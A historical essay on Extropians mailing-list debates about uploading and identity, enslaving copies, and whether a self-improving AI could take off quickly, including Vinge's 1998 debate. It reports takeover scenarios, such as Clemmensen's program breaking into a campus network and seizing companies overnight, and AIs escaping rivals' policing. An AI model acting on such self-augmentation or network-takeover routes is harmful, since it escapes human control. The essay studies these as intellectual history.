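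Newstrom had a twin, and he did not see why making his twin more like him should make his own death any more acceptable. He asked Finney whether he would become a slave, happy in the knowledge that his copy was free, or take a pay cut as long as the copy kept the full salary. Finney said no to both, because the copy's mind would by then differ from his own. He might accept death only if someone copied him while he was unconscious and destroyed the original before it woke, so that it never had an experience the copy lacked. This keeps the pattern view but makes it much narrower. It covers a traveller who is copied and destroyed while asleep, but not a worker in Hanson's economy, where copies lead separate lives from the first day.

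In his longer statement of May 2000, *Can I kill a Copy?*, Newstrom (2000) defined what he wanted to avoid as a permanent loss of consciousness and control. He compared killing one of two copies to cutting off an arm because the other arm was just like it. He would trust only a transfer that joined the two brains, let a single consciousness experience both bodies, and then slowly withdrew that consciousness from the old body. Emlyn, another member, also accepted only gradual replacement, and gave the example of an old axe that has had several new heads and handles. Clark said he would also prefer the gradual method if he were one of the first to upload, but only because it would catch small bugs early. He thought the speed made no philosophical difference.

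Max More thought survival came in degrees. He wrote his 1995 doctoral dissertation on the subject and later summarised it in *Abstract* (More 2014). The dissertation builds on the work of the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that a person's survival consists in psychological connections over time. More argued that these connections still count when an abnormal and unreliable cause preserves them, so a person could survive being uploaded. On the list, Gregory Sullivan suggested in October 1997 that Bostrom link to the dissertation from a new website on transhumanism, and altamira (2000) recommended it after finding it in a web search. In March 2000 a critic called its argument sleight of hand and "gibberish", and More declined to debate identity with someone who took that tone.

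More (2000), in *Identity, copies, and survival*, tried to reconcile the two camps by separating two meanings of "identical", being exactly alike and being one and the same thing. Two copies of More could not both be one and the same as the original, because then they would be one and the same as each other. More did not think this mattered, because each copy would carry on his psychology and he would have survived as two people. Whether one copy's survival makes up for the other's death depends on how much they share. He compared surviving as a 95 per cent accurate copy to waking from cryonic suspension with 95 per cent fidelity. A year later, More said he would not be happy to die and leave his life to a copy made weeks earlier, but would far prefer it to dying without one.

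This view handles old backups better than the other two because it does not need a moment at which a copy suddenly stops being you. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism*, a later academic article, describes a difficulty with it. Believing that uploading can work requires the view that a person is just a pattern, but according to Parfit, survival matters less on that view than people think, which weakens the reason for uploading. Max More had rejected that conclusion in his dissertation, holding that Parfit's theory does not make death less significant.

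In October 2002 Lee Corbin posed the question as a thought experiment. You find a frozen duplicate of yourself, made a few minutes ago, with ten million dollars on top of the ice. Either the duplicate and the money are vaporised, or you are, and the duplicate wakes up rich. Corbin would choose to be vaporised, and said that Hanson would too. Yudkowsky replied that some people might be willing to die so that a different person, almost exactly like them, could pursue the same goals with ten million dollars. Clark thought a gap of a few minutes was too long and would accept only a second or two. Corbin told him he only needed to change his attitude, since people who take the sleeping drug midazolam forget the last half hour of an evening without fearing for their identity. The comparison is weaker than Corbin thought, because the person who takes the drug wakes up in the same body, and Newstrom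 and Clark disagreed about whether that matters.

### Deleting, owning and enslaving copies

Newstrom's question about killing copies drew several answers. Zero Powers thought killing any sentient being, including an exact replica, should be a crime. Eugene Leitl saw nothing wrong with deleting one of two copies in exactly the same state, except that it would prevent a future individual from developing. He considered this less than murder and very much like an abortion. Michael Lorrey replied that abortion happens before birth, while two living copies were more like infant twins and would diverge almost instantly. He made an exception for uploads that nobody had activated, and for two that willingly merged. Someone in the thread also mentioned that keeping copies in the same state would take effort, particularly on noisy hardware in remote locations. Newstrom eventually decided that he and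 one of his opponents agreed about every case and disagreed only about which ones to call killing a copy.

Property got less attention. In 1997 someone asked who should receive the prize if a runner won a race and then made a copy before the ceremony. Clark, in *Does a copy know?*, said to flip a coin because both had an equal claim. In Hanson's example, a lawyer keeps her job, her spouse and her paintings while her copy starts from scratch, but he assumed this to keep the example simple. For crimes, he suggested holding every copy responsible for what any one of them did, with fines where possible, so that a family of copies could insure itself. Under "one man, one vote", whoever can afford the most copies can win the election. Hanson thought the rule might need substantial modification but did not propose a replacement.

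Hanson's paper warns that uploads could be enslaved. A pirate who stole one copy could make millions more and torture them into working in secret. Hanson also advised against treating uploads as property, mainly because sharply segregated classes tend to rebel. When Bradbury predicted in July 2000 that many people would object to using a conscious machine as a slave, Hanson described how a company might avoid their objections. It could start with a cryonics patient who was already legally dead, and keep its uploads from talking to the public in human ways. It would choose someone meek, who would accept a modest life and being turned off when necessary. Hanson wrote that this "might not be right", but that people could be remarkably blind when it suited them.

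Finney thought using frozen patients in this way would be "the height of immorality", because they could not have given informed consent. He also doubted that a company could hide an upload that did intelligent work, since somebody would have to check its output for cries for help. Hanson answered that secrecy was unnecessary, because people already bought goods from foreigners whose working conditions would outrage them next door. He also saw far more basis for thinking of uploads as inhuman than there had ever been for thinking this of black slaves. Curt Adams agreed that many people would believe what they wanted to about thinking machines. Hanson insisted that he was not advocating slavery and that his wage argument did not need it, which is true, but his meek upload would be in much the same position as a slave.

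### Selection for those who copy

Besides poverty and the loss of rights, members worried about what kind of people would be left. Hanson expected investors to look for capable people with the "most extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay their loans. Drugs or even torture might change values faster. He did not advocate such experiments, but he thought someone would try them if they worked. Uploads who were reluctant to copy themselves would shrink as a share of the population. Those who copied themselves wildly would also lose out in the long run, because selection would favour whoever earned the best return on each copy and would remove any leisure that did not pay for itself.

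Selection would also change how people felt about death. Some copies would run out of money and lose their bodies. Hanson expected the future to belong to uploads who found this little worse than being too drunk to remember a party. His economy would therefore reward Corbin's willingness to be vaporised for ten million dollars, whether or not that attitude is correct. In November 2002 another member predicted that a mother's love for her child would one day seem small beside a person's love for their duplicate. Corbin answered, "Yes, and that's the way it should be!"

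A more immediate fear was that the first uploads might kill people. In July 2000 one member took Emlyn to be saying that "there is more than a 90% chance that the first uploads would kill me". The member asked whether Emlyn was a special case or expected over 90 per cent of everyone to die. The member also wondered whether Emlyn would kill people after uploading first, and joked about starting an "Anyone but Emlyn" faction.

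## September 1996: can a machine improve itself into a superintelligence?

In September 1996, list members argued about a route to a superhuman mind that would be quicker than uploading. An intelligent system would redesign its own hardware and software, then use its added intelligence on the next redesign. Members called this self-augmentation, and AI researchers now usually call it recursive self-improvement. Dan Clemmensen thought the process could be complete in weeks, but Robin Hanson disagreed.

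The disagreement surfaced on 3 September in a thread called *Thinking about the future...*. Bostrom had claimed that a single malicious AI, far beyond human intelligence and without rivals, could probably annihilate humanity within decades. Hanson agreed that such a machine would have everyone at its mercy, but he thought no AI was likely to be very far ahead of the others, so they could police each other. Clemmensen thought Bostrom's "decades" should be weeks, because an AI could easily add to its own computing power. He also thought that even an AI without malice would probably destroy humanity as a side effect, unless preserving people was one of its goals.

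The next day Bostrom explained why Hanson's police might fail if Clemmensen was right. If each breakthrough helped an AI make the next one, the leading AI would pull ahead, perhaps winning before anyone else knew there was a contest. Even if progress was slow, he added, later AIs might be descendants of the first and share its values. Whether anyone could restrain a dangerous machine therefore depended partly on how fast it could improve itself.

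### Why nobody has colonised the stars

A second thread began on 8 September with *Darwinian Extropy* (Robbins, 1996), which responded to a forecast, attributed by Robbins to Max More, that superhuman minds would compete like organisms and strip the solar system for raw material. Robbins asked why such minds, if they were insatiable, had not already converted every star system. Perhaps they were not insatiable, or humans were the first to get this far.

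Clemmensen suggested another answer the same day. A superintelligence, or SI, might use up its own solar system and never leave it. If it wanted as much computing power as possible, sending matter to another star would leave it less to compute with at home. It would also think extremely fast, especially if it turned itself into a neutron star so that signals had less distance to cross. In *Paths to the Singularity*, an essay from that April, Clemmensen (1996) put the speedup at between a million and a billion times. A probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light needs more than forty years to reach the nearest star, which would feel like more than forty million years to a mind running a million times faster than ours.

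Hanson had a professional interest in this because he was working on a paper about what he called the Great Filter. He reasoned that since nobody has visibly colonised the galaxy, some step between lifeless matter and an expanding civilisation must be extremely unlikely. In an August post, *The Great Filter*, he had doubted that every member of every advanced society would lose interest in expansion, and one exception would probably be enough for expansion to happen.

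Hanson treated Clemmensen's suggestion as a claim about discount rates, meaning how much less a benefit counts for each year of waiting. He thought that competition sets these rates, because the agents whose rates best match the growth open to them come to dominate. If computing power at home doubles every year, a probe that takes fifty years to yield a return must return about 10^15 times the resources put into it. Once the SI has used all the matter in its system, growth at home stops, and a probe that returns twice the resources put into it is a good investment. Patient agents would then come to dominate and would send probes.

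Clemmensen replied that this assumed many agents, whereas he was imagining a single SI in control of each star system. These SIs might all independently conclude that star travel was uneconomical. Hanson asked what process could give them all the same preference, since natural selection would favour the opposite one. Sandberg doubted that a single mind could run a solar system. Signals would take so long to cross it that the parts would need a lot of autonomy, and he saw no reason why some of them would not set out on their own. Clemmensen answered that an SI would probably have conscious control of its own architecture. He said he was only claiming that his scenario was plausible, and Hanson replied that Clemmensen had only shown it was possible.

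Bostrom then worked out that the scenario required a small loss of resources to cut the SI's computing power greatly at every level of wealth, while a small gain added almost nothing. He found this hard to believe, because a probe would take very little of the SI's resources and a colony might bring returns for billions of years. Clemmensen replied that he did not really believe SIs would act this way. He thought their motives were incomprehensible to us and had meant the discount rate only as an example of why they might all stay at home. Hanson made a much stronger case on this point, arguing that even if no one in nine out of ten star systems wished to see the distant universe, there was still a filter of 10^20 to explain.

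In *SI = corporation?*, Lyle Burkhead (1996) jokingly reposted Bostrom's analysis with "corporation" in place of "SI" throughout, and asked what the difference was. Bostrom answered that members had been using "SI" to mean something very much more intelligent than any human or any existing group of humans. Burkhead's question was still a good one, because companies already reorganise themselves and buy better tools without exploding in intelligence. Hanson had been asking Clemmensen why an SI would be any different.

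### A person and a workstation

Clemmensen later thought he had lost *Paths to the Singularity*, but Damien Broderick had saved a copy and reposted it in 2002. In the essay, Clemmensen predicted that the Singularity would start when some technological entity became modestly more intelligent than the cleverest human. By intelligence he meant "technical creativity", so the entity would by definition be good at inventing improvements to itself.

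Clemmensen expected this first SI to be a computer working with one or more people, rather than an AI working alone, because AI research looked to him almost entirely academic, with major gaps still to fill. The people would set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions, while the computer would store and retrieve information, do the calculations, and present the results as a moving picture. He thought a joystick and a microphone would be enough for the people's replies, since a child playing a flight simulator shows how fast a person can make decisions with simple controls. In his view, only the software was missing. He called the combined entity the ">Web", using the list's sign for "greater than".

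In October, Clemmensen described how a superintelligence (SI) might arise. At two in the morning, a graduate student at MIT finishes a program that helps people make decisions and tries it on its own code. He uses the improved version to improve the operating system, then spreads it to the other workstations in his dormitory. By four o'clock he is breaking into the campus network, and by six the program is running on the whole Web. By the end of the trading day he controls a collection of companies. In the April essay, Clemmensen had allowed up to three weeks for the step from computers to factories if an intelligence no better than ours directed it. He thought an SI might need only hours. In September he expected the first SI within a decade.

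Hanson asked why this entity should be any better at changing itself than a person or a company. Clemmensen answered that it could understand and reprogram itself. When Hanson asked why it would understand itself any better than we do, Clemmensen conceded that nobody understood the basics of human thought, which was why people could not redesign their own minds. But he argued that engineers did understand computers and that an SI would too, so it could keep improving the part of itself that was a computer.

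Hanson compared this to the world economy. Economists understand its basics and can improve it, but good changes are hard to find and each one usually helps only a little. To Hanson, Clemmensen seemed to be assuming a long series of easy "big wins". Clemmensen said he was, based on thirty years of evidence. Computing capability had been doubling every eighteen months, a trend that Yudkowsky would use two months later to predict the date of the Singularity. Every year, people had argued that physical limits were about to slow the doubling, but it had continued. Clemmensen added that computer companies already used their own machines to design the next generation. He saw these companies as primitive precursors of an SI, not yet integrated tightly enough for runaway self-improvement.

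The April essay also argues for hurrying. If the SI turns out to be bad, delay will not save anyone for long, and if it is good, everyone who dies during the delay will have missed it. Clemmensen thought trying to design a good one was futile, because another group would get there first or the SI would outgrow its design. The argument fails if people can influence the result, since a delay might then be worthwhile. By September he seemed less sure that they couldn't. He told the list he was still trying to figure out how transhumanists could help an SI develop a morality that included preserving humanity.

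### Hanson's answer

Hanson gave his fullest reply late on 23 September. He agreed that the doubling would probably continue, but he did not think it depended much on how clever the researchers were. If it did, companies would pay a higher premium for people with high IQs. If it depended strongly on the number of researchers, companies would hire many more. He thought there were plenty of good ideas, and the big expense was the "grunge work" of trying them out. Intelligence helped a little in picking the ones that would work. How much testing the industry could do depended on the size of the world market for computers.

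Suppose a team needs ten days to think of an improvement and ninety days to test it. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster would finish in a little over ninety days instead of a hundred. To go much faster, it would have to speed up the testing, some of which involves building things and waiting to see whether they work.

Hanson also wrote that tightly integrated groups had already tried to augment themselves, with little success, though he did not name any. He attributed progress to many small improvements across the whole economy. He thought uploads and AIs would make mental labour more productive and the economy would grow faster than before, but he saw no reason to expect "a flash of super-accelerating growth".

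Eugene Leitl sided with Clemmensen. Leitl argued that a system can improve itself without fully understanding itself, for example by trying random variations of a design and keeping the ones that work. He also thought Hanson was greatly overestimating how well anyone understood the economy. He wrote that there was no point in looking for comparisons because a feedback loop in intelligence had no precedent. Hanson replied that there was one, since research improves education, which makes people better at research, and this loop had never exploded. Leitl conceded the precedent but said that only cooperation between researchers had improved, while the intelligence of each had stayed almost constant. He argued that in the new loop both the number of minds and the intelligence of each would grow, over weeks or months.

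The two sides continued into October under the title *What is Intelligence?*. Hanson suspected that the others believed in some "special central quality", apart from knowledge and speed, that would suddenly shoot up once minds could alter their hardware. In a passage that Clemmensen quoted, Hanson suggested that being smart might mostly mean knowing a lot and thinking fast. He was still arguing about this in 2008, in a debate with Yudkowsky that was later published as a book. Hanson was also unimpressed by Clemmensen's video-game interface. People already made very rapid decisions in war games and financial trading, he wrote, and this had not made the economy grow fast.

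Hanson then asked why the takeoff had not already happened, since people had been using computers to build better computers for half a century and growth had been fairly steady. Clemmensen replied that the process had not yet reached critical mass, and that the power available to his imaginary student was rising much faster now that machines were joining the internet. In 1998 he compared the situation to a liquid cooled below its freezing point, which stays liquid until someone drops in a crystal. The computers on the internet were the liquid, and some program that nobody had written yet was the crystal. This explains why steady growth in the past need not continue, but it would also explain a takeoff that failed to happen for many more years, since Clemmensen could not say what the program had to do.

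### Sandberg's lesser minds

In a passage that Clemmensen quoted on 10 September, Sandberg argued that minds below the human level would come first, then minds at our level, then better ones. He thought everyone in the thread seemed to assume instead that a superintelligence would appear out of nowhere, like a workstation at MIT that transcends overnight and takes over the world. He expected people to learn about the dangers along the way, unless growth was very fast and uncontrolled. He also expected the first superintelligence to live among many lesser minds, like a giant among many human-sized beings, armies of dog-sized ones and trillions of Lilliputians.

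Clemmensen answered that Sandberg's lesser minds were presumably AIs with no human component. He argued that if the first SI was an experimenter with a workstation, it could skip those stages because the human already supplied human-level intelligence. This is a fair reply about the order of events, but it does not show that the jump would be fast, which Sandberg had named as the exception to his own forecast.

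### Which premises had support

Hanson accepted Clemmensen's good evidence that computers would keep improving, but Clemmensen had much less evidence that one small group could produce the improvement by itself. An industry of many companies had produced those thirty years of doublings, with a growing market and a great deal of testing, so the trend fits Hanson's account of progress at least as well as Clemmensen's.

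The human partner is also a problem for Clemmensen's argument. He included a person in the system because computers could not yet recognise patterns or make decisions well, but by his own account nobody knew how to improve the human part. If the person's decisions take up a fifth of the time needed for each redesign, even an infinitely fast computer can make the process only five times faster. For runaway improvement, the computer would have to take over the person's decisions too, which requires the AI that Clemmensen considered too hard. In 1998 he still gave a near-zero probability to a pure AI coming first, although he thought an SI might later choose to drop its human component.

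Hanson's argument from hiring also has a gap. Companies can only hire humans, so the salaries they pay show at most what differences within the human range are worth, and little about the value of a mind well outside it. The number of researchers companies hire at human wages also doesn't show that extra researchers would be useless. Hanson himself predicted in his paper on uploads that copying would make skilled labour very cheap, and companies could then afford far more research and much more of the grunge work. He could accept all this and still call it faster growth. But he gave no figure for how much faster, and a high enough growth rate would look like a burst to anyone living through it.

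Clemmensen's decade ended in 2006 without an SI. Sandberg was right that many lesser minds would come first, and programmers now use some of them to write code, including code for new AI systems. This resembles Clemmensen's idea of a person and a computer improving the computer together. It does not show that a runaway will follow, because Hanson also expected AIs to make mental labour more productive. Hanson and Clemmensen disagreed about how much progress would then speed up, which depends on how much of the work still has to wait for tests or people.

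## September 1998: the debate with Vernor Vinge

Two years after his argument with Clemmensen, Hanson organised a debate on the same question and persuaded Vernor Vinge to take part. Hanson explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine a particular claim. He therefore chose Vinge's version of the concept and invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, and Vinge responded to each. The argument continued on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998, where anyone could join in. Hanson had told members about the debate in August, in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998), which limited each comment to 1,500 words.

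Most of the contributors were familiar from the list, among them More, Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky, Damien Sullivan and Hanson himself. The novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin and the quantum theorist Michael Nielsen also wrote comments. Those who did not write included Minsky, Moravec, Drexler, the physicist Freeman Dyson and I. J. Good, whose "intelligence explosion" Vinge had quoted. Eight of the comments, not including Yudkowsky's, reappeared in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* as Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

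### Could people understand a superhuman mind?

In his responses, Vinge summarized his position in two points. If technical progress continued for a few more years, people could plausibly create superhuman intelligence, and progress after that would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He had taken the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics, where it marks a place where a simple model fails and a more complicated one has to replace it, and he did not mean that anything would become infinite.

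Bostrom thought the word "Singularity" covered at least three separate claims: that progress would become extremely fast (Verticality), that minds would become far more capable than ours (Superintelligence), and that the result would be impossible to predict (Unpredictability). He thought the first two could be true without the third. In his contribution to *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, he called Unpredictability a "mental block". If nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well. He thought a superintelligence would probably spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that its makers' values would largely determine what it did with the matter it reached.

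Finney had a humbler argument, which he first posted in July and reposted for the debate. People often said that posthumans would be to us as we are to insects. Finney replied that insects do predict people, at the level of detail that matters to them (*Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, 1998). A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is often right, and lice and cockroaches have thrived by living with us. People might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans while missing almost everything in their thoughts. This is limited comfort, since insects can't foresee some of the dangers people pose to them, such as pesticides.

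Hanson and Sullivan went further and denied that such a gap existed. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people have general language and well-developed sciences of the mind. Sullivan compared human and superhuman minds to two computers, one with little memory and one with a lot. He thought a difference in kind would be more like the one between a wristwatch and a computer, and he saw no evidence of such a difference between us and a superhuman mind. Yudkowsky gave a good answer when he asked whether a trained, immortal chimpanzee that simulated your brain by hand would understand your thoughts. The chimpanzee could follow every step and still not understand the point of the calculation.

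Vinge still leaned towards a strong form of unknowability, but admitted he had no "killer argument" for it. He had also come to find a milder possibility more plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman was not much deeper than a person but had extraordinarily good intuition. This satisfied Hanson, who wrote in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998) that the remaining issue was speed. Most people would accept that our descendants might become incomprehensible to us over a billion years, but Vinge thought this was likely within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

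### Why would it be fast?

Vinge argued by analogy that progress would speed up. Natural selection tests designs on living animals, so it can go no faster than real events. People can try things out in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought computers could bring a similar speedup by running such simulations faster than brains do.

Hanson took this to mean that progress depends on the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He objected that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much change in the rate of progress. Finney suggested that there might have been too little computing power to matter so far. If it kept growing, it would exceed that of all human brains within a few decades, and problem-solving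 ability might then grow with it. Hanson replied that even then, growth would only be as fast as the growth in computing, a doubling about every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge.

Even an economy that doubled every two years would be extraordinary, because it would be 32 times larger after a decade. Hanson took the possibility seriously, and a week after the debate officially ended he described what he considered the best case for something like a Singularity. In *Singularity: The Trendline Argument* (1998), he and Finney discussed Hanson's finding that the doubling time of the world economy had fallen in several fairly distinct steps over history. Another step might bring it down to two years within a few decades. Hanson tentatively suggested that growth was limited by how quickly the number of workers could rise, a limit that uploads or AIs would remove. He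 and Vinge therefore disagreed about whether the change would take years or weeks, and about whether anyone had given a proper argument for weeks.

### More's doubt and Yudkowsky's reply

Max More had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive, but he questioned whether superintelligence would quickly follow. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists had not made anyone much smarter. He also argued that a faster mind of the same quality would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. He thought large gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

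More also doubted that a superintelligence could transform the world quickly, because it would need money and the cooperation of people and companies that worked at their own pace. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and noted that businesses had used computers for decades before the productivity gains began to show.

Yudkowsky called More's first doubt the best objection anyone had raised, and answered it in *Human AI to superhuman* (1998). His answer concerned a seed AI, a program built to rewrite itself into a much smarter one. He described its progress with three quantities. Power is the raw computing available, efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets from a given amount of power, and intelligence is the result. A more intelligent program is better at optimising its own code, which raises its efficiency and so its intelligence again.

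Yudkowsky expected the program to get stuck until it could understand its own architecture, and then to improve in a "sharp snap upwards". How far it improved would depend partly on how inefficient the first version was. If the programmers did a poor job, their seed AI might need a hundred times the power of a human brain to reach the point where it could redesign itself. If it then became as efficient as the brain, its old abilities would need only 1 per cent of the hardware, leaving 99 per cent for new ones. If the programmers did a very good job, the AI might reach human level on a tenth of the brain's power and have no hardware to spare. It could then stay at that level for years, through two or three doublings of its hardware, though he put the upper limit at ten years.

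This is a more careful answer than "AI will improve itself", and it explains why clumsy programming could make the jump larger. But the AI can remove the waste only once. To keep going, it must find other improvements or build better hardware, and Yudkowsky assumed that by then it would be clever enough to do both. He gave no calculation for the ten years.

Hanson disputed the idea that a few breakthroughs would be enough. In *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), he argued that if AI depended on half a dozen big insights, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good at AI as the experts. He considered this plainly false, and concluded that most of the expertise had to consist of many small insights. Yudkowsky had cited EURISKO, a program by Doug Lenat, as one of the big wins. Hanson replied that Lenat had drawn the opposite lesson and gone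 on to collect common-sense facts one at a time.

John Clark then asked what would happen if AI did need a billion small insights but machines found them at an astronomical rate. Hanson replied that he would need to hear why the rate should rise so much. His reply was weaker than the question, because his argument shows that progress takes a lot of work but not how long that work would take a very large number of fast workers. Hanson had thought about such workers extensively, including in his paper on uploads.

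Bostrom tried to avoid the software problem. *Singularity: The nanotech-uploading argument* (1998) starts with mature nanotechnology, which would make it possible to upload people and to build a computer the size of a sugar cube with a million times the power of a brain. An upload running a million times faster than a human brain would live through more than 2,700 years in a day. Bostrom gave his uploads a molecular laboratory that worked at similar speeds, so that they would not have to wait for human experimenters, and concluded that the whole process could take less than 24 hours. One member objected that a lone human with unlimited time probably could not recreate what a whole society had achieved. The objection is only partly fair, because Bostrom had more than one upload in mind. The bigger weakness is that he assumed the fast laboratory, even though slow testing was one of More's main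 reasons for expecting delay.

### Companies as superintelligences

On 13 September, in a post called "Singularity: been there, done that", Sullivan argued that the superhuman minds had already arrived. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, yet companies produce both. Language, money, writing and law let people form large organisations that can tackle a problem and then dissolve, as American industry did when it switched to war production in the 1940s and later returned to civilian work. A chief executive has an ordinary human mind but bases decisions on far more processing than one mind could do.

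Burkhead had made the comparison as a joke in 1996, but Sullivan based a forecast on it. He thought that joining brains directly would be revolutionary for the people involved, but that the larger process would continue much as before. Even if somebody dissolved into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities", national income would rise only modestly. This is a good argument against the claim that superhuman ability must immediately produce an explosion, but it is weaker as a forecast, because every company so far has been made of people, who take twenty years to raise and cannot be copied or redesigned.

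Vinge had some sympathy with Sullivan's view. He attached to his responses an essay in which corporations, along with bacteria, serve as models for a gentler kind of evolution. When bacteria compete, the losers often pass their genes to the winners, and when a company fails, its staff usually survive and take their knowledge elsewhere. Vinge hoped that superhuman minds on a network might compete in the same way, merging and splitting without anyone having to die.

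### Vinge's ranking

On 16 September Hanson forwarded a message from Vinge to the list. *Singularity: Vinge responds* (Vinge, 1998) divided the possible futures into three: no recognisable Singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. Several technologies could lead to either kind of takeoff. Yudkowsky had used "takeoff" in a similar way a few days earlier. He wrote that enhancing human intelligence would have a long takeoff, because people would have to improve the technology, which would then have to improve people, while an AI could skip a step by improving itself.

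Vinge also ranked scenarios by likelihood, while calling it foolish to bet on them. He put a very hard takeoff first, starting in a system of many small networked processors. His second scenario was that no Singularity would happen, because people would never learn to manage very complex software. Two gentler routes tied for third. One was intelligence amplification, in which tools make people smarter, although he thought this might turn explosive after a slow start. The other was "Metaman", the idea that humanity and its machines were growing into a single organism. When Vinge discussed such ideas at an AI conference in 1982, someone in the audience thought the Metaman version had already happened centuries earlier.

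Vinge put the most dramatic outcome first and complete failure second because he was fairly confident about hardware and much less confident about software. In his reply to More he imagined a law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Moving from hardware a thousand times better than the hardware of the day to hardware a million times better would then only double the benefit. If hardware power doubled every two years, the effectiveness of software would rise by the same small amount every two years. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted that he had no way of measuring effectiveness. Alexander Chislenko, another commenter, made the same point by joking that if we can model an insect today and our computers become a million times faster, "all we'll get is a lot of very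 fast insects".

Vinge suggested a way to tell which future was coming. If programmers went on specifying every step of what their systems did, he would bet on failure. If the most powerful systems became more like animals, unpredictable in detail but reliable enough to be useful, the Singularity was probably on its way. Developers now train the leading AI systems on data and cannot fully predict their behaviour, which is quite close to the sign he described. This is stronger evidence about whether superhuman AI is possible than about how fast it would take off.

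### The recursive Moore's law

On 18 September Hanson turned to the closest thing he had found to "a coherent argument for explosive economic growth". *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998) quotes a passage from Yudkowsky's web page *Staring into the Singularity*, a version of the calculation in Yudkowsky's 1996 letter about nanotechnology. In the passage, computers reach human level and take over the work of making computers faster. As in the letter, each doubling of speed takes half as much calendar time as the one before. The first doubling takes two years in this version, so the total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., or four years instead of the letter's three.

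The table compares this with ordinary growth, in which every doubling takes two years. Computing power starts at 1 in both cases.

| Years passed | Latest doubling took | Power with shrinking doublings | Power with steady doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 year | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.5 | 6 months | 8 | 3.4 |
| 3.75 | 3 months | 16 | 3.7 |
| 4 | – | infinite | 4 |

If C is computing power and t is time in years, the shrinking doublings follow the curve C = 4/(4 − t). Its growth rate is dC/dt = C²/4, which has the form dC/dt = kC². C is squared because greater computing power has two effects. A 10 per cent improvement adds more, and the computers find each improvement sooner because they think faster. Steady doublings involve only the first effect, so they follow dC/dt = kC, with k about 0.35. Growth is then exponential, and C becomes very large but never infinite.

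The first equation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each doubling instead needs 1.5 times as much thought as the one before, the doublings still get shorter, but the total time rises from four years to eight. At 1.9 times, the total is forty years. If each doubling needs twice as much thought, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and growth is only exponential. Above that ratio, progress slows down. Hanson had made this criticism in general terms in his written comment, observing that computers had made engineers much "smarter" without accelerating Moore's law, because the design work had become harder too.

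In his post, Hanson supported this claim with evidence about staffing. If the rate of improvement depends on how much thinking goes into it, adding researchers should have shortened the doubling time. The human population had tripled since 1930, and the number of people working on computer hardware had grown over half a century, but the doubling time had not fallen to match. Hanson asked whether anyone had exact figures for the number of researchers. He also doubted that doubling the research staff next year would halve the doubling time.

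This is good evidence that the work was getting harder, though it does not measure exactly how quickly. Extra people must coordinate and often duplicate each other's work, so a thousand more researchers may achieve less than the same researchers thinking a thousand times faster. But faster thinking would not speed up the testing that Hanson had stressed in 1996.

Sullivan objected to a different part of the passage, the statement that "constant, unenhanced minds" had produced Moore's law so far. Engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and he doubted that they could have built current chips without the previous ones. The feedback that was supposed to start the explosion had therefore been running for years, and growth was still exponential. He accepted that computers would take over more of the work, but asked why the result should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".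 In terms of the equations, he was asking what justified the second C. The loop might speed up once machines replaced human designers, if the humans had been slowing it down, but the passage assumes this without giving a reason.

Yudkowsky replied within hours that he had meant the calculation as an illustration of positive feedback, and agreed that nothing justified extending the doublings forever. The day before, he had called the argument from Moore's law "specious". He still thought it useful as a "least-case" argument, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. Hanson answered that a least case has to be a real lower bound, and that his and Sullivan's criticisms suggested this one was greatly optimistic. Hanson was right, because leaving out some sources of speed does not make an estimate cautious if it also leaves out the main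 source of delay.

Despite the explanation, a reader still took the illustration literally in August 2001. He redid the arithmetic and concluded that the curve would go vertical in March 2004. Yudkowsky told him that it was a metaphor, and that even in the metaphor the curve would start only once there were AI researchers as good as human ones.

### A Manhattan Project and an hour

Yudkowsky based his actual forecast on his own abilities. With an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project and computing power equal to a human brain's, he thought he could have a mind with superhuman scientific and technological abilities running within five years. He expected the Singularity to follow between one hour and one year later. With substantially less computing power, he thought he would need about ten years, but a large fraction of the existing internet would be enough. He concluded that humanity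 had "passed the point of no return in 1996".

Yudkowsky was still a teenager and had never built an AI of the kind he had designed. For the last step, from a superhuman mind to a transformed world, he relied on Drexler's claim that nanotechnology would allow very fast construction, and he described his own knowledge of nanotechnology as an amateur's. Hanson kept asking for something that other people could check. On 17 September he listed ten processes that Yudkowsky might accept as comparisons, including the growth of cities, the domestication of animals and progress in AI research. Yudkowsky rejected them all, on the grounds that he had designed the AI and did not need to reason by analogy. When Hanson then asked for a technical analysis, Yudkowsky answered that he could fake a graph of power, intelligence and speed, but that it would be "a statistical lie".

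Yudkowsky was honest in refusing to invent numbers, but this left the five years and the one hour without visible support. He offered no comparisons, equations or working program, so readers could assess only his confidence in his design.

### Where danger came in

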